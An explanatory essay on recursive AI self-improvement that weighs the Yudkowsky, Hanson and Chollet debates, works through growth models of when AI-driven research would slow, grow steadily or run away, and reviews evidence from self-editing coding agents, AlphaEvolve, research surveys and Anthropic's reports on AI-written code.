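His 2013 paper illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that the physicist Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, the reaction levels off. If it leads to more than one, the reaction grows. The Chicago pile reached a ratio of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same ratio, the output would have doubled every tenth of a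 second.

So growth depends on how large the return from each round is and how long it takes to arrive. An AI that finds better algorithms can use them quickly, but one that needs new chip factories must wait for them to be built.

But a threshold doesn't make moderate growth unlikely. Returns can fall as the easiest improvements run out, and slow steps in the loop can hold it to an ordinary pace. The world economy has long used inventions to produce further inventions without stalling or exploding. Yudkowsky attributes this steady growth partly to human brains staying the same, but his 2013 paper also includes a middle case, "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up an economy that keeps growing exponentially. Whether an AI loop stalls, grows steadily or explodes depends on how fast its returns diminish, not just on whether AI can improve itself.

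### Would one system run away?

Hanson also expected AI to speed up growth. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted in 1998 that the world economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's view as a gradual revolution in which each technology helps people invent the next, as gears led to steam engines and then railways. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether a single AI system could get far ahead of everyone else.

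Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that secretly builds tools for improving its own tools, until it can take over most industries. Tools have always helped improve other tools, but by his count at most three bursts of such improvement have substantially changed the world's economic growth rate.

The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to UberTool's plan. In 1962 he proposed that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its inventions had not made it dramatically better even at improving its own tools. Hanson thinks such tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thinks too little of the team's progress improved its ability to make more,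 since tools like the mouse did not make Engelbart himself more intelligent.

How far one system gets ahead also depends on what others can copy. Early humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees partly because chimpanzees couldn't acquire their genes. Countries can copy one another's technology, which helped China grow at about 8% a year while Australia, already richer, grew at about 3%. In Yudkowsky's most extreme scenario, a few AI projects keep their methods secret, and their designs differ so much that improvements to one don't easily transfer to another. These conditions may not hold, but AI could improve itself without them, so the loop could be new and very fast even if many developers shared its benefits.

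### Is civilisation already the loop?

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that people have long been part of a self-improving system. They design AI with the help of language, books, computers and one another, so the self-improving system is civilisation, and AI will be one more part of it. In an interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Meyer's *The Intelligence Explosion* reports a similar argument by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas that earlier leaps in intelligence were social and that AI continues the series.

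Chollet also thinks that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Someone with great potential 10,000 years ago had no books and few intellectual challenges. He argues that if brains mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power, and they don't.

Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked. He agreed that every mind needs surroundings but pointed out that this is also true of chimpanzees, and it didn't stop humans from becoming much more capable than them. He argued that all human brains have nearly the same design, so we can learn little from differences between people about what a different design could do, just as studying the cleverest chimpanzee wouldn't suggest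 that a related species could reach the Moon.

Chollet had cited a theorem that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world has regularities, and that some methods can use more of them than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance suits only one kind of biased coin. Laplace's rule of succession can learn the bias of any coin. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it puts the chance of heads next at

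$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance of heads on the next flip. A person can also notice a repeating sequence of heads, tails, tails, which the rule would treat as a coin that lands heads a third of the time. So some minds can be more general than others, even if none is good at everything.

Yudkowsky's best evidence against the need for a whole civilisation is AlphaGo Zero. After three days of playing against itself, the program surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many generations. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can run as many realistic tests as needed. AlphaGo Zero shows that a fast inner loop can overtake human culture on one task, but it did so with a fixed learning algorithm that DeepMind's researchers had written.

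The disagreement about bottlenecks is over how much research time faster thinking would shorten. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but their computers ran no faster, progress might speed up fiftyfold. That would require faster thinking to shorten all but about 2% of the time research now takes. If it left 20% unchanged, progress would speed up less than fivefold.

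Chollet adds that science has progressed at a roughly constant rate, with no more progress in physics between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous fifty years. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames human institutions for the lack of acceleration. Yudkowsky cites the growth of the world economy against Chollet's wider claim that self-improving systems do not grow exponentially in practice. That is a fair counterexample, although an economy can grow without its scientists making discoveries any faster.

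Chollet is right that feedback between tools and their makers is old. People have long used computers to design computers, for example. But his conclusion that AI would change little also assumes that AI will remain one component among many that still depend on people. Yudkowsky's argument is about what could happen if that stopped being true.

### Faster, or able to change more?

A loop can be fast without changing its optimiser, and it can change its optimiser slowly, as repeated gene editing for intelligence would.

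| Loop | What does the improving | How far the loop changes it | One round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Mutation, mixing of genes and selection | Mostly in small steps, with rare large changes such as sex | A generation |
| Science | Human brains, with tools and institutions | The tools and institutions, but hardly the brains | Days to decades |
| AlphaGo Zero | A learning algorithm written by people | Not at all | One game |
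| Editing genes for intelligence (hypothetical) | Human brains, with tools and institutions | The brains as well as the tools | 20 years or more |
| AI research done by AI | AI models, with less and less human help | Each new model can replace the old one | Typically months |

A few months is slow for learning but extremely fast for replacing an optimiser. That is the best reason to count AI research by AI as a new kind of loop, and it holds even without an intelligence explosion.

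The change from the old loop to the new one can still be gradual. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. While people choose the experiments and judge the results, their brains remain a protected level inside the loop, and Chollet's description fits well. It fits less well as AI takes over those decisions, because better models can then improve how the next models are made.

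## When does a faster loop lead to runaway growth?

A few simple equations show when AI that improves AI would slow down, grow steadily or run away.

### One equation, three outcomes

Let $A$ stand for the capability of AI systems on some scale, and suppose that the speed at which $A$ rises depends only on how high it already is. Economists usually write this as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

The left side is the speed of progress, $k$ is a constant that sets the pace, and the exponent $r$ gives the strength of the feedback.

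- If $r = 1$, doubling $A$ doubles the speed of progress. $A$ grows by the same percentage every year, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. This is exponential growth.
- If $r$ is less than 1, doubling $A$ less than doubles the speed. The percentage growth rate keeps falling, although $A$ can still become very large.
- If $r$ is greater than 1, doubling $A$ more than doubles the speed. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, and $A$ reaches infinity at a finite date. This is singular growth.

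With an exponent of 1.2, $A$ can reach infinity by a particular date because each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doubling times that shrink at this rate add up to a finite total, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. With an exponent of 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so the total time grows without limit.

If $k = 1$ and $A$ starts at 1, the solutions for these two exponents are

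$$A = \frac{1}{(1-0.2t)^5} \quad (r = 1.2) \qquad\qquad A = (1+0.2t)^5 \quad (r = 0.8)$$

At $t = 5$ the bracket in the first solution is zero, so $A$ is infinite. In the second solution the bracket is 2, so $A$ is 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32.

| Time | $A$ if $r = 0.8$ | $A$ if $r = 1$ | $A$ if $r = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
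| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

The three columns have similar values at $t = 1$, so someone with rough data from that period would struggle to tell which column described their situation.

People who apply this equation to AI think it might describe a stretch of history better than an exponential does, and then stop working. Few of them, if any, expect AI capability to become infinite. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, so the curve gave the wrong forecast even though it had fitted for a very long time.

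### Where the exponent comes from

To say anything about AI, we need a reason to expect one exponent and not another. Most recent work starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is how productive each of them is.

The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda), which is at most 1, describes crowding. Researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, output rises by 62%.

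The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find once people have found the easy ones. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and technology becomes four times as advanced, the same researchers will achieve half the percentage growth they did before.

With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on $A$ is $1-\beta$. This is less than 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed past steady growth to the growing population, which supplied more and more researchers.

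AI could supply them much faster. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people, and let $A$ measure how efficiently they use computing power. When $A$ doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If $C$ is the computing power available for research, then $L = CA$, and Jones's equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

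If $C$ stays fixed, $\delta C^{\lambda}$ is a constant, and we are back at the first equation with $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. Better AI adds $\lambda$ to the exponent because it provides more researchers, and subtracts $\beta$ because the next idea is harder to find. Growth is singular if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. For example, $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$ give the exponent 1.2 in the table above, and swapping the two values gives 0.8.

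The philosopher Toby Ord points out that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec used the same substitution decades ago. The substitution assumes that AI does all the research, although other models let AI's share rise gradually. It also increases the number of AI researchers without making them more intelligent, so Ord thinks "labour explosion" would be a better name. The real process could be faster, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. It could also be slower if research needs better ideas, because even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would probably achieve very little.

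### How large are the returns?

Measuring $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately is hard, but measuring their ratio is easier. In Jones's model, the percentage growth rate of technology is $\delta L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. Each doubling of researchers multiplies this rate by $2^{\lambda}$, and each doubling of technology divides it by $2^{\beta}$. If growth has been steady, these two effects must have cancelled out, so technology must have doubled $\lambda/\beta$ times for every doubling of researchers. This ratio is called the returns to research. If it is above 1, $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, so a fully automated loop would have singular growth in this model.

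Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked in a 2025 report whether automating AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion, and many people now use their notation. Their $r$ is the returns $\lambda/\beta$, whereas $r$ here is the exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$. Both exceed 1 when $\lambda > \beta$, but their values generally differ. Returns of 1.2 could come from $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, which make the exponent 1.1, or from $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.25$, which make it 1.05. With $k = 1$ and $A = 1$ at the start, $A$ would reach infinity at $t = 10$ in the first case and $t = 20$ in the second. So an estimate of returns can suggest whether growth would run away, but it isn't enough to calculate when.

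Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by Davidson, collects the main estimates. Epoch AI studied efficiency gains in several areas of AI and found between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of output for each doubling of research input. Davidson and Tom Houlden adjusted for several other factors, including kinds of progress that efficiency does not capture, and arrived at 1.2 doublings, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%.

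Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI think the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they made their own estimates by counting research papers, and got central values above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But counting papers about language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models rely on, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. The measure of output is also crude, because it is an average rate of improvement over several years.

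They also tried a different measure of research input, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. By their figures, each year its spending on compute multiplied by about 3.7 and its staff by about 2.3, while language models became about three times as efficient. Compute takes about two thirds of the research budget, so the weighted total input multiplied by about 3.2 a year. Efficiency therefore doubled slightly less often than the input, giving returns of about 0.96.

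That number assumes compute and staff grow together. In a software loop, AI labour would grow while the number of chips stayed the same. If labour accounts for only a third of the input, as the budget suggests, the returns fall to a third of that number, or about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill say the same correction takes all their estimates below 1. Whether the correction is right depends on how well clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, which nobody has measured properly.

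On the other hand, OpenAI also benefits from research at universities, whose staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. If so, the total input grew more slowly than OpenAI's figures suggest, and the true returns are higher. Small changes in method therefore move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

Jones designed his model for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. An automated laboratory might increase its research labour a thousandfold in a few years. The model has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. In reality, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

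### Rounds take time

Ord builds that waiting time into the mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Forethought published in August 2026. He begins with a smaller point about the original equation. There, all growth faster than exponential is singular, but this is only because the equation uses a power of $A$. The equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A \ln A$$

also gives super-exponential growth, but $A$ never reaches infinity. If $A$ starts at about 2.7, it passes 10<sup>64</sup> at $t = 5$ and is still finite. Research might follow this equation if $A$ were the number of AI researchers and each contributed slightly more in a larger community, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world could hold infinite knowledge.

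If progress is continuous, this kind of growth is an unlikely in-between case, since raising the logarithm to the power of 1.01 is enough to make the growth singular again. But research happens in rounds, which makes this in-between growth much more likely.

Ord compares the rounds to a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. Sound from the speaker crosses the room to the microphone and comes out louder. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are so short that we hear a smooth howl. With AI, the steps can take months or years.

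Suppose each round takes one unit of time and adds $A^2$ to $A$, which starts at 1. If $A$ instead grew continuously at a rate of $A^2$, it would reach infinity at $t = 1$. With rounds, $A$ goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. It stays finite at every date, whatever the rule for the gains, because only a finite number of rounds have happened by then and each adds a finite amount.

Singular growth therefore requires the rounds themselves to get shorter. If $T_n$ is the time that round $n$ takes and $\Delta A_n$ is what it adds to $A$, Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when

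$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \ \text{is finite} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \ \text{is infinite}$$

For growth to run away, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up to more than any limit. Rounds that shrink towards zero can still take infinite time in total if they shrink too slowly. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on take a finite time, but if they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, although so slowly that the first billion rounds take only about 21 units of time.

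Very large gains cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Ord illustrates this with two loops. In the first, round $n$ takes time $1/n$ and multiplies $A$ by 2<sup>A</sup>, but $A$ never reaches infinity. In the second, round $n$ adds only $1/n$ to $A$, but $A$ reaches infinity in finite time because each round is slightly shorter, taking $1/n^{1.01}$.

But the loop that never reaches infinity grows far faster at first. If both loops start with $A = 1$, each completes four rounds in just over two units of time. By then, $A$ has 620 digits in the non-singular loop and is about 3 in the singular one, which takes about 100 units of time to reach infinity. Whether growth is singular depends on the very distant end of the curve, so someone worried about the next ten years needs to know how much each round adds and how long it takes.

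Those two quantities are easy to confuse because people often combine them into a doubling time. A loop that doubles $A$ every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. In the sequence that ended with 3,263,442, the doubling time fell from one unit to less than a tenth of a unit while the rounds stayed the same length. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero shows that growth is super-exponential, but not that it is singular.

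### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff's example from 1985 shows what shrinking rounds could do. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals. Suppose this takes two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. When the computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

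$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

The rounds add up to four years and the speed doubles in each one, so the example meets both of Ord's conditions. Moravec later found that the rounds don't have to halve in length. If generation $n$ machines are $n^2$ times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If they are only $n$ times as fast, the total has no limit.

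Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because the factory needs that long to make the new chips, however fast the designers think. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it now takes a month, as does every doubling after it.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Month reached, no minimum | Month reached, one-month minimum |
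|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 7 | 128 | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 2 minutes before month 48 ends | 61.5 |

Without a minimum doubling time, the twentieth doubling would take two minutes, in which the AI systems would have to design, make and install a new generation of computers. With the minimum, growth settles into an ordinary exponential. Speed then doubles every month, which multiplies it by 4,096 each year. The minimum removes the singularity but delays a millionfold increase in computer speed by only about a year.

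The minimum doubling time therefore matters a great deal. If no doubling could take less than six months, the speed would be eight times the original after three and a half years and would then quadruple each year. That is fast, but it gives people much more time to respond than a shorter minimum would.

Growth becomes exponential here because each round doubles the speed. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear. If each round brought a bigger percentage gain than the last, growth would stay super-exponential even with rounds of a fixed length.

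### From seconds to decades

AI can improve AI in several ways, and the time each round takes varies enormously. Ord gives the example of the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work, which an AI system can rewrite in seconds. A better pretraining method takes months to produce a better AI because developers have to train a new model with it. Developing a successor to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

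The 2025 Forethought report also estimates how likely each type of loop is to accelerate once AI does all the work. It calls these estimates very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict.

| What AI improves | Main delay in one round | Chance that this loop alone accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software, including training methods | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 65% |
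| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

The software loop has the shortest rounds but is the least likely to accelerate, because it depends on new ideas, which get harder to find. In the slowest loop, robots could build more robots and factories. Twice as many robots could build twice as much, so the returns are about 1 even without new ideas, as long as raw materials don't run short. Forethought thinks there is about a 90% chance that all three loops working together would accelerate, though the acceleration would probably start slowly.

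A fast loop can also run out of things to improve. Ord expects that a model rewriting its own scaffold would make some gains and then stop improving, because the model itself would be no better than before. Going much further would require a new model, and each round of the loop would then take months again. Speeding up one part of the research therefore doesn't make the whole process equally fast.

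AI might also shorten the slower rounds. Eth and Davidson considered a case in which each generation of AI makes the next one quicker to train. Training time could then keep falling, and growth would be singular if it fell quickly enough for ever. They don't expect that, and neither does Ord, who thinks every kind of loop has some minimum length. If each round also improves $A$ by a constant percentage, he expects four phases:

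1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace.
4. AI approaches some upper limit and progress levels off.

In this picture, an intelligence explosion is mainly the transition from a slow exponential to a fast one, and it is more dramatic the more the two rates differ. Ord warns that even a simple change of pace could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, society would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

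### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists ask how many people each infected person infects. If the answer is more than one, the disease spreads, and if it is less than one, the outbreak dies out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to improvements in AI:

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

In this formula, $a$ is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. The factor $\chi$ (chi) is the share of that benefit that remains after people have checked the AI's work, tested it and built it into the next model, and $\sigma$ (sigma) is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. If $R$ is greater than 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round, and if it is less than 1, the effect fades.

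This is closely related to Jones's model. In that model, when AI does the research, a 1% gain in $A$ raises the growth rate by about $\lambda$% by adding labour and lowers it by about $\beta$% by using up ideas. The reproduction number is then $\lambda/\beta$, the same as the returns to research. Burtsev's version adds the steps between a good idea and a better model, lets all the quantities change over time, and allows people to remain in the loop. A laboratory where people review AI's work quickly and use most of it can have a higher $R$ than a fully automated one that produces many unusable results.

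More money or staff can speed up progress without changing $R$, because they bring both the benefits and the harder problems sooner. So fast progress doesn't prove that AI is amplifying its own improvement. That amplification could also be under way while progress is still slow, because gains may build up gradually when $R$ has only just passed 1, as they did in Fermi's reactor.

The delay between an improvement and its effect on research limits how fast the gains can build up. If this delay is $\tau$ (tau), a small gain can grow at a rate of at most

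$$\frac{\ln R}{\tau}$$

For example, if $R$ is 1.2 and the delay is half a year, a small lead can grow by a factor of at most 1.2 every six months, or 44% a year, however much money the laboratory spends. With a delay of one month, it could grow almost ninefold in a year. This fits with Ord's finding that a fixed delay allows super-exponential growth but not a singularity.

Burtsev simulated several cases with a half-year delay and a fixed upper limit on progress. $R$ rises at first because AI's work becomes easier to use and then falls as the remaining problems get harder. The simulations record when AI reaches two levels of ability on a chosen set of tasks, first broad competence and then much better performance.

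| Highest value of $R$ | Years to broad competence | Years to the higher level | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys with median dates around 2050, and nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, so the rows are more useful for comparison than as forecasts. Feedback too weak to amplify itself still brings the higher level forward by 22 years. In the row where $R$ barely passes 1, it falls back below 1 well before AI reaches broad competence, yet both dates come much sooner. Stronger feedback shortens the gap between the two levels far more than the wait for the first one, so AI could approach broad competence at a fairly ordinary pace and then go well beyond it in very little time.

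The loop can run across several laboratories. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, their improvements would fade in isolation. But if each improvement also helps the other laboratory, with a strength of 0.4, its total effect is 1.1, which puts the pair above the threshold of 1. An explosion is therefore compatible with Hanson's view that AI insights spread through a large community. In Burtsev's scenarios, laboratories that share their advances take 2.8 years to get from broad competence to the higher level, while secretive ones take 6.1 years, even though the open laboratories put in 20% less effort. The scenarios also differ in several other assumptions, so they show that sharing can matter, but not how much.

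### What could measurements show?

Ord thinks that measuring whether the exponent is above 1 would provide some evidence about whether growth is singular, but could not be decisive. The answer depends on the whole curve, including the parts that AI hasn't reached yet. Returns might be high now and fall later, or be low now and rise later.

Suppose that some measure of AI capability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would follow $e^{0.05t^2}$, where $t$ is the number of months. After a year it would be more than a thousand times as high as at the start, but it would never reach infinity. This growth would therefore not produce a singularity, although many people would take the first three months as a sign that one was coming.

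The choice of measure also affects the shape of the curve. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace on the Elo rating scale. Elo is logarithmic, so it is equally correct to say that the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Switching to a logarithmic scale can make super-exponential growth look exponential or slower, but a singularity would remain, because the logarithm of an infinite quantity is also infinite.

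Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right makes an average of one mistake per hundred tasks. At 99.9% it makes one per thousand, and at 100% the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite, even though the tasks may be quite easy. Ord thinks the same could happen to the time horizon, the evaluation group METR's popular measure of AI progress, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete.

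Burtsev suggests that tracking the length of the rounds directly would be more useful, and that governments might require leading developers to report how long theirs take, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. He would also measure how much of AI's research work ends up in the next model, and whether each gain in research ability speeds up further research more than the last one did. A developer could start collecting these figures before any acceleration was visible from outside.

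## How much does AI already improve AI?

AI systems can do a lot of AI research without forming a loop of their own, if people still decide what to try and what to keep. Even a loop that runs without people won't necessarily speed up, because each improved system may be no better than the last at making further improvements. The clearest evidence on both points comes from small experimental systems that rewrite parts of themselves. Evidence from the large laboratories is messier, but it concerns the most capable models.

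### A program that edits itself

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove that a change to a useful AI system will help. A new tool may improve one model's performance and worsen another's, and the only way to find out is to try it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests changes instead of requiring proof that they will help.

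Their system is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold that lets it run commands and edit files. Since the scaffold is also a program, the agent can edit its own. One round has five steps:

1. A fixed rule chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that have scored well and have few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent looks through the records of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
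3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt 200 in all.
5. The new agent enters the archive unless it has lost the ability to edit code. It can enter even if it did worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were the kind a programmer might make, such as letting the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, or having it make several attempts at a task and using a model to pick the best.

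The archive mattered because progress was uneven. In rounds 4 and 56 of the SWE-bench run, an agent scored lower than its parent, but its descendants later beat every earlier agent. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded these agents.

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, or roughly eight hours per round with two rounds going on at once, and using the language model was expensive. The researchers monitored the runs for safety, but no person chose or approved the individual changes. The language model's weights, the tests, and the rules for choosing parents and filling the archive stayed fixed throughout, so most of the optimiser was still what Yudkowsky calls a protected level. Retraining the model would have cost far more, so Zhang and colleagues left that for future work.

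Zhang and colleagues also checked whether gains in one round helped the next. In a comparison run, the first agent did all the editing, so the agents improved but the editor never did. Scores in that run rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This is good evidence that better agents were also better at making agents. It shows that self-improvement kept progress going for longer, but not that progress sped up. They also leave open whether improvement would have continued past 80 rounds.

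The evolved scaffold still helped when the model changed. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19% of tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23% and 33%. Scaffold improvements can therefore carry over to newer models, although the loop that finds them cannot produce those models.

### 23% and 1%

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its system for evolving computer programs, had found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training the company's Gemini models. The code for this calculation ran 23% faster, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

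Both numbers are correct, but the 23% is the speedup of one piece of code and the 1% is the time saved on the whole training run. Code that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if the total fell by 1%, that code must have taken up about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. On a three-month training run, a 1% saving is less than a day.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this gain reaches the system that produced it. Engineers chose the target and wrote the tests, the search ran automatically, and people then put the result into use. The saving made one later step slightly quicker. Google DeepMind did not show that the next version of AlphaEvolve found more improvements because of it.

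### How many systems change the loop itself?

Academic work on self-improving AI has grown very quickly, but little of it lets a system change how it improves itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what each system improves.

| What the system improves | Papers |
|---|---|
| How it behaves in use, including its answers, notes and tools | 393 |
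| Its weights, through training on data or scores it generated | 340 |
| The judge that decides which results are better | 318 |
| AI research itself | 139 |
| None of these (papers on theory, limits and safety) | 60 |

In nearly all the papers, an automatic test or another model scores the improvements, while people audit the results and decide what to use. Few systems generate, check and apply their own changes without human review, and even fewer also rewrite their own definition of "better". Most of the 318 papers about judges describe attempts to build a more reliable judge, which people still check.

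Researchers have practical reasons for keeping an outside check. In earlier experiments, language models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside information mostly failed and sometimes made their answers worse. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement works best where the check is strongest, as with a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and worst where a model only assesses itself.

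*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reaches a similar result from a smaller sample. Of 45 self-improving systems, 69% relied on something a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. In nearly all of them, the procedure that made the improvements never changed.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two exceptions, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, which can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changes the search by choosing each parent agent for how well its whole line of descendants performs, instead of for its own score. This resembles the selection for the ability to evolve that Watson and colleagues explored in living things, except that here people wrote the rule that favours this ability.

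The survey's counts are approximate because its sample favours recent work and one person did the sorting. A bigger problem is that companies publish only some of what they do, so Chen and colleagues may have missed the most advanced self-improvement.

### Inside Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

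Code is an input to research, so more of it doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with AI as without it, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people tend to misjudge such things. AI now writes most of the code, while people still set the goals and review much of the work. The share of code written by AI can't show whether one generation of models helped produce the next one sooner.

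Anthropic repeats a more controlled test for every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

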